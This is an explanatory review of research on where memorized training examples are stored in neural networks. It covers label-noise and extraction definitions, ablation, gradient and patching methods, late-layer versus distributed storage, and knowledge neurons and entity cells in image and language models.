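# Where memorized content is stored inside neural networks

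## What it means for a network to store a memorized example

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training goes through many examples and repeatedly adjusts each weight to make the output slightly less wrong. Most of what the network learns is general, so a network trained on photographs of frogs can label new photographs of frogs. But a network can also reproduce particular training examples, including ones that don't help it with any other example, and researchers call this memorization. Memorization matters for privacy and copyright because people can sometimes extract private or copyrighted text from a model. Researchers disagree about where in the network a memorized example is stored, and whether it is stored in any particular place at all.

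GPT-Neo 125M is a small language model, a network that takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) prompted it with 50 tokens of a newsletter sign-up form that starts "headlines out of Washington never seem to slow". The model reproduced the next 50 tokens of the form exactly, including the notice about Google's privacy policy. Replacing the single word "email" in the prompt with a random token shortened the exact match by 45 tokens.

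In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues assigned a random wrong class to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A picture of a frog might be labeled "truck", for example. An image network trained on this collection gave the assigned wrong label for more than 99% of the relabeled images. Nothing about a frog suggests "truck", so the network must have learned that pairing from that one example.

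In both cases training left a trace in the weights, but no weight contains the words of the sign-up form. The words appear only when the whole network runs, so "the form is stored in layer 3" has to be a claim about what layer 3 contributes to that computation, or about what would happen if someone changed that layer.

### Two working definitions

The definition for images relies on wrong labels, which researchers call label noise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. Several reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only about 10% on new ones, the same as guessing among ten classes. Random labels leave no pattern to learn, so the networks had memorized the training labels they got right. Maini and colleagues randomized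 only a tenth of the labels, which lets an experimenter compare memorized and ordinary examples in the same network.

Label noise is a cheap stand-in for a broader definition by Vitaly Feldman, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, give as a difference between two probabilities. For an example with input x and label y:

memorization = P(a network trained on all the data outputs y for x) − P(a network trained on all the data except this example outputs y for x)

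For an ordinary frog labeled "frog", both terms are near 1, so the difference is near 0. For the frog labeled "truck", the second term is near 0, so the difference is near 1. Measuring this difference properly means retraining the network many times with examples left out, which takes more computation than most researchers have. Using mislabeled examples avoids the retraining, but they may be stored in different places from rare, correctly labeled ones. A wrong label contradicts the rest of the data, while a rare but correct example is just hard to predict from it. Maini and colleagues therefore repeated several of their experiments on atypical images with correct labels.

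*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition for text. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if it directly follows a k-token passage in the training data and the model produces it when prompted with that passage under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. In the paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes "My phone number is" with the number. The prompt is called the prefix, the string to reproduce is the suffix, and reproducing it token for token is verbatim memorization. By this measure GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, memorized at least 1% of its training data.

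Studies set the details differently, and the settings change the answer:

- **Prefix length.** In a test set weighted toward often-repeated text, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of sequences from the 6-billion-weight model with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. Wording counts as well as length. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that the model GPT-2 continued the prompt "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, and "pi is 3.14159" with 799.
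- **Exact or near match.** Stoehr and colleagues required all 50 suffix tokens to match. Others allow a few differences, measured by Hamming distance (the number of positions where the tokens differ) or Levenshtein distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other). Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, show a passage of *The Great Gatsby* that fails the exact greedy test on the model Llama 1 13B, although random sampling would produce the exact suffix about one time in seven.
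- **Suffix length.** A short suffix may simply be easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with passages dated after training ended. With 10-token suffixes, the rate of false positives was about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. With 50-token suffixes it was close to zero in absolute terms.

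A network may store a text even when attempts to extract it fail. Cooper and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, meaning that it gives those passages a higher probability than any passage of a comparable unseen book. The model would reproduce only 12.3% of the book verbatim within 100,000 attempts. An edit that stops the model from reciting a text under greedy decoding may therefore leave much of that text stored in the network.

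### The parts of a network

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each input. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) would change if each weight moved slightly. A lasting memory has to be in the weights, but much of the evidence about it comes from activations, and it is easy to find something in an activation and assume, perhaps wrongly, that the nearest weights store it.

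A network's weights are arranged in layers, each working on the output of earlier ones. A neuron is one hidden unit in a layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Convolutional image networks slide small filters across a picture, and for these networks Maini and colleagues count a whole channel, which is one filter's output over the entire image, as a neuron.

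Most language models today are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, and every layer adds its results to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention heads add information from other positions. Each head computes how much weight each earlier token should get and brings over a transformed version of what those positions contain. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers, work on one position at a time. GPT-Neo 125M has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. A final matrix turns the stream into scores for the possible next tokens.

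### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, and their arithmetic comes apart neatly. Let x be the vector that enters the layer. Neuron i has an input vector kᵢ and an output vector vᵢ. Its activation is hᵢ = f(x · kᵢ), where f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is

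o = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

This identity is exact, which is why so many studies work with neurons. Switching off neuron i removes its one term from the sum, as Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) note in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret the formula as a lookup. Each kᵢ is a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and each vᵢ is a value that raises the scores of tokens likely to come next. (These are different from the "keys" and "values" in attention heads.) To test this, they sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training prefixes that activated each neuron most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron, such as text ending in "substitutes" or text about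 television shows. The evidence for the values is thinner. The researchers checked how often the token that a neuron's value scored highest was the one that actually followed the prefix that activated the neuron most. The rate was close to zero in the lower layers and at most 3.5% in the upper layers, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still means that nearly all neurons didn't match.

The word "memory" can mislead because most of the patterns the students described, such as a shared topic or a shared last word, recur across many texts, whereas a memorized example is one that the network gets right without help from a shared pattern. A layer also doesn't usually look up a single entry. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of its neurons' top predictions. A later paper, *Transformer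 Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of these layers, which seems about right. The formula allows one neuron to carry a memorized suffix but gives no reason to expect it.

### Four meanings of "stored here"

Someone who claims that a component stores an example may mean any of these:

- The component holds the information. Its weights contain what sets this suffix or label apart from others.
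- The component is needed for recall. Without it the network no longer gives the memorized output.
- The component is used only for that example, so that removing it leaves everything else intact. Researchers call this specificity.
- The component is a convenient place to edit. Changing it changes the output in the way the editor wants.

The standard way to test whether a network needs a component is ablation, which means disabling the component, usually by setting its activation to zero, and running the network again. Two toy networks show how poorly this test can identify which components hold the information.

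In a toy example, neurons A and B both become active on a memorized prefix, and each adds 1 to the score of the correct next token. The correct token therefore scores 2, while the next-highest token scores 0.6. Ablating either neuron alone lowers the correct token's score to 1, which is still the highest. Neither neuron appears to matter when tested alone, although together they store the entire memory.

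Real networks have this kind of redundancy. Maini and colleagues reset one layer of a trained image network to its starting weights and retrained that layer on correctly labeled images only, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the wrong labels, although the new layer had never been trained on them, so the other layers already held enough information to produce them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a related problem in language models. After an experimenter ablates one attention layer, another layer compensates, so judging the ablated layer by the damage underestimates what it normally does.

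The other toy network has memorized three texts, each stored in its own neuron. A relay, perhaps an attention head, passes forward a number that identifies the prefix (1, 2 or 3), and each neuron becomes active only on its own number. If the relay is set to zero, the network can no longer produce text 1. An experimenter who checks only text 1 will conclude that the relay stores it, even though the relay holds no text. Checking texts 2 and 3 would expose the mistake, because the network can no longer produce them either. Editing the relay can still change which text the network produces. If the relay is made to send 2 instead of 1, the network outputs the second text after the first prefix.

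A similar gap between holding information and editing it appears in practice, at least for facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts to layers of GPT-J and then overwrote the facts at various layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that to 94.8%. A fact such as the location of Paris appears in many texts, so it is not a memorized example in the sense used here, but the result does undercut any argument that information was stored in a particular place because an edit there worked.

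### Gradients and patching

Gradient attribution ranks components without removing any. The experimenter computes the gradient of the loss on the memorized suffix and looks for the components where it is largest in magnitude. Stoehr and colleagues scored each component by the largest absolute gradient among its weights. One backward pass covers the whole network. The method also works better on the two-neuron toy example, because the correct token's score has the same gradient with respect to A as to B, so both neurons are identified. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and the components that most easily change the loss may not be the ones that store the text.

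Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. Hase and colleagues describe a version called causal tracing. In their example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then repeats the noisy run but overwrites the activations at one spot, often a few adjacent layers, with those saved from the clean run. If the probability recovers, the relevant information was present at that spot. To study memorized text, Stoehr and colleagues patched activations between runs on an intact prefix and the same prefix with one token changed. Patching can show where information travels during a run, but it does not distinguish a relay from a store, because copying the relay's 1 into a run on a garbled prefix makes the first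 neuron supply the text as before.

### Distributed and entangled

A memory is distributed if it is spread over many components and no single one is decisive. It is entangled if the components behind it also serve general abilities, so that removing either harms the other. A memory can have one property without the other. Suppose a thousand neurons each contribute a thousandth of the push toward a memorized suffix and stay at zero on all other text. That memory is distributed but not entangled, because ablating any one neuron has almost no effect, and ablating all thousand deletes the text without affecting anything else. Now suppose a single neuron produces the suffix and also closes quotation marks in ordinary prose. This memory is entangled but not distributed, because ablating that neuron removes the suffix and also stops the network from closing quotation marks.

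In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) review evidence that verbatim recall in language models is entangled with general language modeling and can't be attributed to specific weights alone. Whether recall is entangled matters when an attempt to remove memorized text goes wrong. If the text survives after a hundred neurons are ablated, the memory may be distributed, and a wider search might still find the rest of it. But if the ablation removes the text and also destroys the model's grammar, finding more neurons will not help.

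## The view that memorization happens in particular layers

In 2023 Maini and colleagues argued against what they called the common belief, that networks memorize examples in their last few layers. This belief fits how researchers often describe image networks, with early layers picking out general features and later layers picking out very specific ones. A memorized example is about as specific as anything a network learns, so the last few layers seem a natural place to look for it.

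### The case for late layers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how many layers a network needs to process an image before its answer is effectively fixed. They saved every training image's activations after each layer. For a given image and layer, their nearest-neighbor probe finds the 30 training images with the most similar activations and returns the most common label among them. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the probe's answer matches the network's final output and keeps matching it at every later layer. A depth of zero means that the probe already gets the network's answer from the raw pixels.

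Mislabeled or confusing pictures had larger depths than clear ones. To see how a network handles wrong labels at each layer, Baldock and colleagues randomized 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on the altered dataset. In the early layers, the probe tended to predict a mislabeled image's original class, because a frog labeled "truck" still had frogs for neighbors. In later layers, the probe's predictions matched the original labels less often and the wrong labels more often. During training, the network likewise gave these images their original labels first and the wrong ones only later.

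Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, reached a similar conclusion from the shape of the activations. At each layer, the images with one label produce a cloud of activation vectors, which the paper calls a manifold. Suppose P clouds in an N-dimensional space are each assigned at random to one of two groups. A flat surface can usually separate the groups if the clouds are small and flat, but usually can't if they spread out and overlap. The manifold capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a flat surface can still usually separate the groups.

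The researchers shuffled half the labels in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained VGG-16 until it fit nearly all of them. They sorted the mislabeled images into clouds by wrong label and, separately, by true label. In the early and middle layers, the wrong-label clouds had a capacity near 0.04, the theoretical minimum, so those layers had not grouped the images by their wrong labels. The true-label clouds there looked just like clouds of new images. From the second-to-last convolutional layer on, the capacity for wrong labels rose steeply, while the capacity for true labels fell below its level earlier in training.

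After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), Stephenson and colleagues also reset one layer's weights to their values from an earlier epoch and left every other layer alone. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 raised accuracy on new images to more than 90% of its peak during training, even though the three linear layers after it kept their final weights. Rewinding late layers had a similar effect in the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet-18. This is the strongest evidence for late layers because it comes from an intervention, but a layer can harm a network's performance on new images without itself holding the wrong labels.

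The same paper explains why networks learn wrong labels late in training. Take the weight that connects a feature in the second-to-last layer to the score for class α. The part of its gradient that depends on the labels is

−average over examples of [P(α | x) × (φ(x) − φ̄)]

where P(α | x) is 1 if example x has the label α and 0 otherwise, φ(x) is the feature's activation on x, and φ̄ is its average activation. If images labeled "truck" tend to share the feature, their terms add up. If the labels are random, the terms nearly cancel, leaving a remainder that shrinks with the square root of the size of the dataset. So the correct labels dominate at first. This accounts for the timing but does little to explain why memorization would end up in late layers. Stephenson and colleagues checked whether the gradients faded before reaching the early layers, and they didn't. The weights of early layers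 even took longer to settle than those of late layers.

### Testing one layer at a time

Maini and colleagues tested whether memorization happens in particular layers, using two convolutional networks of different depths, ResNet-9 and ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. They trained each network for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong.

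The gradient accounting compares, layer by layer, the gradient from the mislabeled images with the gradient from all the others. The two were about the same size, and no layer stood out. Because the mislabeled images made up only a tenth of the data, each one contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as an ordinary image. In ResNet-9, the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions. For most of epochs 10 to 30, when that network learned the wrong labels, their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) stayed below −0.75 in every layer.

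These numbers are weak evidence about where memorized content is stored. Once training has nearly settled, the total gradient is close to zero, so its two parts must be similar in size and opposite in direction, whatever the layer stores. Maini and colleagues did find that the total was much smaller than either part. Even a large gradient changes the weights very little if another gradient cancels it.

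For layer rewinding they used the same procedure as Stephenson and colleagues, but measured accuracy on the mislabeled training images instead of on new images. Until epoch 30 the networks reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. If the last layers stored those labels, resetting those layers to their weights from before epoch 30 should have removed most of the labels, but accuracy on them barely fell. Rewinding certain other layers did lower it, but which ones depended on the network and the data. In ResNet-50 the third block of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10, and the fourth on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The layers that mattered for wrong labels also mattered for correct ones, so the drop in accuracy may reflect their general importance.

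The layer-retraining test described earlier avoids that problem. When Maini and colleagues ran it on ResNet-9, the last few layers were among those that passed, meaning that the wrong labels came back.

If the wrong labels don't come back after a layer is retrained, that doesn't show the layer stored them. Many settings of the layer's weights fit the correctly labeled images, and retraining may arrive at one that doesn't work with the information in the frozen layers. This happened on MNIST. While layer 5 was retraining, the network at one point gave over 70% of the wrong labels, but by the end it gave fewer than 10%. The peak proves that the other layers held enough information to produce most of those labels.

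Even if one layer can be retrained without losing the memorized wrong labels, the memory might still be confined to late layers, because the last two layers could each hold a complete copy. An experimenter has to retrain several layers together to rule this out.

Maini and colleagues repeated the retraining test on correctly labeled but atypical images, which networks usually get wrong when trained without them. Every layer passed, whereas layers 4 and 5 of ResNet-9 had sometimes failed with mislabeled images. What the network had learned about the atypical images was therefore even harder to tie to one layer.

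### Readable late, stored earlier

An early layer can store a wrong label that becomes readable only in a late layer. Suppose an early layer describes each image with two numbers, one for frog features and one for truck features. An ordinary frog gets (10, 0) and an ordinary truck gets (0, 10). To fit a wrong "truck" label on one frog, training has adjusted the early layer so that this frog gets (10, 1), and the extra 1 is all that the network has memorized about it. The frog's nearest neighbors are still frogs, so a probe at this layer returns "frog". A later layer then compares the first number with 20 times the second, which gives 10 for frog and 20 for truck, so the network outputs "truck". The wrong label becomes readable only after this multiplication, even though the multiplier contains no information about this image.

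The toy network also shows how retraining can fail. If the later layer is retrained from scratch on ordinary frogs and trucks, it may end up comparing the two numbers directly. The network then classifies the memorized frog as a frog, because 10 is greater than 1, even though the later layer never stored anything about that image. But if the correctly labeled images include an unusual truck at (12, 1), the new multiplier has to be above 12, and the network gives the frog the wrong label again.

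Even the rewinding result of Stephenson and colleagues could come from a network like this. Any new frog image whose second number happens to be 1 will be classified as a truck. Resetting the multiplier to an earlier value, such as 2, corrects all of these errors, so accuracy on new images recovers even though the later layer stored no memorized content.

Prediction depth and manifold geometry are compatible with the retraining results, because they locate the point at which labels become readable, and the weights that hold the labels may lie earlier. The two rewinding experiments are harder to reconcile. Stephenson and colleagues found that rewinding a late layer undid much of the harm from wrong labels, while Maini and colleagues found that it left the wrong labels almost intact. Stephenson and colleagues shuffled half the labels of a 100-class dataset, trained for up to 1,000 epochs and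 tested on new images. Maini and colleagues changed a tenth of the labels in a ten-class dataset, trained for 50 epochs and tested on the mislabeled images themselves. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement.

More recent work on images gives further reason to distinguish what can be read from a layer from what is stored there. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) built a probe that fits a flat subspace to each class's activations at a layer, then assigns a new image to the class whose subspace is at the smallest angle to the image's activations. They changed about 72% of the labels in MNIST and trained a simple network on the result. The network labeled 34% of new digits correctly, while the probe labeled more than 80% correctly using the network's later layers and the same corrupted labels. In many of their networks,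 the probe could also recover almost all the wrong training labels from the later layers, so a late layer can carry both an image's true class and its memorized label.

However, digits are easy to tell apart, and the effect was much weaker on harder data. When Ketha and Ramaswamy randomized every training label and then gave the probe the true labels, it reached 95% accuracy on MNIST but only 4% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1%.

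Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a 12-block vision transformer on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with correct labels. They also gave each image one of 100,000 random labels and trained a small classifier after each block to predict that label from the block's activations. Accuracy rose with depth, from almost zero after the first block to about 70% at the end of the network. But the first block's output must contain at least as much information about each image as the last block's, because the later blocks compute their outputs from it alone. A classifier's failure in an early layer therefore doesn't show that the information is missing there.

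Only the small classifiers learn the random labels in this experiment, because their gradients never reach the transformer. The accuracies therefore measure how easy it is to tell individual images apart at each depth, which is a precondition for memorizing them. Becker and colleagues then added a penalty to the transformer's loss whenever the classifier after the last block succeeded. Accuracy fell in the last three blocks but rose in blocks 2 to 6. Baldock and colleagues had moved readability in the opposite direction by using a loss that doesn't reward confidence. Their network then grouped even ordinary training images by class only in its last layers. If a change in the loss can shift readability this far, prediction depth is at best an indirect guide to where the weights store anything.

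### Encoders trained without labels

An image network can also memorize without labels. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, studied self-supervised encoders, which learn to turn images into useful activations without being told what the images show. Many such encoders learn by making the activations for two altered versions of one picture, such as two different crops, as similar as possible. If an encoder has memorized a picture, those activations should be closer together than in an encoder trained without it. For one image and one layer, the score is

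LayerMem = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁)

where d₁ is the average distance between altered versions in an encoder trained with the image, and d₀ is the same distance in an encoder trained without it. Wang and colleagues average this over many images. A score of 0 means that training on the images made no difference, and the maximum is 1. Because each layer inherits the effects of the layers before it, they also report how much the score increases from one layer to the next.

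| Encoder | Early layer (increase) | Middle layer (increase) | Late layer (increase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, layers 2, 5 and 8 | 0.123 (0.032) | 0.212 (0.027) | 0.308 (0.032) |
| ResNet-50, layers 2, 27 and 49 | 0.040 (0.003) | 0.161 (0.005) | 0.302 (0.008) |
| Small vision transformer, attention layers in blocks 2, 6 and 12 | 0.028 (0.008) | 0.114 (0.009) | 0.281 (0.010) |
| Small vision transformer, MLP layers in blocks 2, 6 and 12 | 0.039 (0.011) | 0.129 (0.015) | 0.303 (0.022) |

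The total memorization score rises with depth in every encoder, but the amount each layer adds does not always rise. In ResNet-9, each convolutional layer adds about the same amount, so the high total at the end comes mostly from adding up the layers, rather than from more memorization in the late ones. In the vision transformer, the MLP layers add more with depth. They also add more than the attention layers, about twice as much in the last block. The difference between the two networks may have more to do with size than with architecture, because the amount added per layer also grows with depth in ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network.

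The highest-scoring images are not the same at every layer. Of the 100 images with the highest scores at layer 1 of ResNet-9, only 16 were also in the top 100 at layer 8, while layers 7 and 8 had 94 of their top 100 in common. The layer where memorization happens may therefore differ from image to image.

Wang and colleagues also scored single units, meaning neurons or convolutional channels. For each unit they found the training image that activated it most, and computed

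UnitMem = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's average activation on altered versions of that image and b is its average activation on all the other images. A unit that responds three times as strongly to one image as to the rest scores 0.5, and one that responds to a single image and no other scores 1. The average score was higher in deeper layers, but some units in every layer, even the first, scored high. Maini and colleagues, who looked for important neurons by a different method, also found them scattered across layers. In a ResNet-9 trained with labels, most units in the later layers responded to a whole class more than to any single image. In the self-supervised version, most units favored single images throughout.

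UnitMem doesn't compare the encoder with one trained without the image, so it is harder to interpret than LayerMem. A unit might respond strongly to one picture only because that picture is unusually orange. As a check, Wang and colleagues trained single units further on one image and confirmed that their scores rose. They also set 10% of the units to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.4% to 49.2% when they zeroed the highest-scoring units, to 56.8% when they zeroed random ones, and to 62.6% when they zeroed the lowest-scoring ones. This shows that the high-scoring units are useful to the encoder, but it doesn't prove that they hold individual images.

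### Text classifiers

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, extended the wrong-label experiments to text and changed several layers at a time. They used four language models with 12 layers each: BERT-base, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m. They trained each one further on 12 classification tasks, with 15% of the labels wrong. Five of the tasks test language understanding, including RTE, in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another. In the other tasks, the model classifies a text by its sentiment, its topic or whether it contains hate speech.

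They applied four localization techniques:

- **Layer retraining** works as in the image experiments, except that it resets one or more layers to their weights from before this further training.
- **Layer swapping** replaces layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels.
- **Forgetting gradients** measure how strongly each layer's weights would have to change to undo the wrong labels.
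- **Probing** trains a small classifier on each layer's activations to tell mislabeled texts from the rest.

To test the techniques, Dankers and Titov first trained models in which training on the task with wrong labels could change only two layers. Swapping and retraining nearly always identified one of those layers as the most important. Gradients and probing did so only a little over 60% of the time. The test favors swapping and retraining because it confines the memory to whole layers, and those two techniques replace whole layers.

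In the models where every layer could change, replacing any single layer usually removed less than 15% as many wrong labels as replacing all 12. In OPT, 7 to 10 adjacent layers had to be replaced to fully undo the memorization, both on RTE and on SST-2, a task that asks whether a movie review is positive. So the memory in these text classifiers isn't just duplicated in two or three neighboring layers. Replacing early layers generally removed more wrong labels than replacing late ones, especially on the language-understanding tasks.

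Dankers and Titov explain the importance of early layers by following the mislabeled texts through the models. For each pair of classes, they drew a line between the classes' average activations and located the mislabeled texts along it. These texts moved gradually from their original class toward the wrong one, starting in the first layers. Swapping the bottom six layers stopped this movement on every task. Swapping the top six had a similar effect on only a few tasks, including TREC, where the model classifies questions by topic.

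This doesn't quite prove that early layers store more, because they might only pass on a cue that triggers a memory stored in later layers. Accuracy on correctly labeled texts hardly changed during the swaps, so the early layers still passed on the information needed to classify them. But they might have lost the small details that distinguish one mislabeled text from others.

The layers that mattered most for memorizing wrong labels were later for some tasks than for others, and the tasks ranked in much the same order in all four models. These layers tended to be later when a model did better on new examples of the task, with rank correlations of at least 0.54 when Dankers and Titov pooled the models. They think this partly supports the older view that early layers generalize and later layers memorize, but only for tasks that a model has learned well. When they repeated some of the experiments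 on a 24-layer version of OPT, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

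## The view that a few neurons hold each memorized example

A few neurons scattered across several layers might store a memorized example, even if no single layer does. Maini and colleagues reached this conclusion about image networks after arguing against storage in the last layers. They compared the idea to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to a person's grandmother. The equivalent in a neural network would be a small group of neurons that supplies one memorized answer and has almost no effect on anything else.

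If this view is right, setting a memorized example's neurons to zero would delete the memory. The network should then fail to give the memorized output however people prompt it, but do everything else as well as before. The most striking support comes from *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024), which studied Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. For 28 prompts, switching off a single neuron was enough to stop the model from copying a training picture.

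### Counting the neurons behind a wrong label

In their ResNet-9 trained on partly mislabeled images, Maini and colleagues counted how many neurons they had to ablate before the network changed its answer for one image. Their search picks one neuron at a time, choosing the one with the largest value of

gradient of [loss on this image − average loss on a random batch of training images]

The first loss favors neurons that matter for this image, and subtracting the second penalizes neurons that matter for other images. The researchers ablate the chosen neuron and repeat the process until the answer changes. The search is greedy. It takes the best neuron at each step without revisiting earlier choices, so a smaller set of neurons may also be enough to change the answer.

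Image networks often change their answer after a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels. Researchers call images altered in this way adversarial examples. Because of the same weakness, a gradient search over neurons may pick a neuron whose removal changes the answer for one exact arrangement of pixels, even though the neuron has little to do with the label. To prevent this, Maini and colleagues added random noise to the image and averaged the network's output over five noisy copies, so that a neuron has to affect the answer for close variants of the image too.

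They ran the search on 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled images and averaged the counts over more than 30 training runs. Changing the network's answer required ablating 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. More than 90% of the mislabeled images needed fewer than ten. Accuracy on the other training images was about 10% higher after the ablations for a mislabeled image than after those for a correctly labeled one.

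### A small store or a narrow margin

Many neurons can store a label even when ablating a few of them is enough to change the answer. In a toy example, 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the "truck" score of a mislabeled frog, for a total of 10. Another 96 neurons, which detect frogs in general, each add 0.1 to the "frog" score, for a total of 9.6. Ablating any five of the "truck" neurons lowers that score to 9.5, and the answer changes to "frog". A correctly labeled frog gets the same 9.6 for "frog", while its runner-up, "cat", scores 8.1, so changing that answer takes 16 ablations. These ablation counts, 5 and 16, are close to the real averages, yet the wrong label is spread over 100 neurons, and 95 of them still add to the "truck" score after the answer has changed.

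Mislabeled images probably have narrow margins, because what the network has learned about frogs counts against the label "truck" on a picture of a frog. The smaller loss of accuracy on other images is also inconclusive, because removing 5 neurons should do less damage than removing 16, whatever those neurons store. A fairer test would remove the same number of neurons for both kinds of image.

Maini and colleagues also suggested using the neuron count to find wrong labels in a dataset. It reached an AUC of 0.89, meaning a randomly chosen mislabeled image has a lower count than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one about 89% of the time. Two older signals that don't involve location do about as well: how late in training the network learns an image (0.87) and how quickly it forgets the image once training continues without it (0.93). Both seem to reflect how firmly the network holds an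 answer, and the neuron count may too.

Maini and colleagues then designed example-tied dropout, a training method that directs memorization to chosen neurons, but its success doesn't show where memorization occurs under ordinary training.

### Knowledge neurons

Similar claims about language models mostly concern facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied how BERT fills in the blank in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored every MLP neuron by

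score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, and P′ is the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with that activation. The formula adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to a. Because all other neurons respond as they normally would, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), the drop in probability from ablating that one neuron. It can therefore underrate neurons that have backups.

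Many neurons that affect the answer might only help with grammar or word choice. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues phrased each fact in several ways and kept the neurons that scored highly for most of the phrasings. They were left with 4.13 neurons per fact on average. This is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because they adjusted the filter until the average was between 2 and 5.

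Changing those neurons gives better evidence. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only by how active they were had almost no effect. Two facts of the same kind shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts of different kinds, such as a capital and a birthplace. Still, a 29% drop would lower an answer's probability from 0.9 to about 0.64, so it would remain the most likely answer.

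Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They identified one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Setting such neurons to zero shifted the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns.

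Niu and colleagues concluded that knowledge neurons hold patterns of which words tend to appear together, and that the final output depends on the rest of the model. They also cite tests in which edits to these neurons produced the intended new fact between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons tied to a person, place or other entity instead of a single fact. They gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. After adjusting for each neuron's usual activation, they ranked the neurons by

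stability = (average activation)² / (standard deviation across phrases)

The top neuron is the candidate "entity cell". In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the candidates for 99% of 200 well-known entities were in the first six of 28 layers. The researchers suppressed a cell by multiplying its activation by a negative number. When they multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's candidate cell by −3, the model's recall of facts about him fell to 12% of normal, while recall about Donald Trump hardly changed. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the cell impaired recall of that entity without disrupting the model generally.

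They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving the model an average entity's activations at that position, and then switching on one entity's cell. On questions that the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time with the named entity's cell switched on, compared with 1.8% with another entity's cell.

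These results are stronger than those for knowledge neurons, but they have limits. A multiplier of −3 reverses a neuron's output and triples its size, which is a stronger intervention than disabling the neuron. The researchers also chose the injection strength separately for each entity. The finding is much weaker in other models. Among cells that passed the suppression test, injection worked for 75 of 131 in Qwen2.5-7B but only 5 of 40 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

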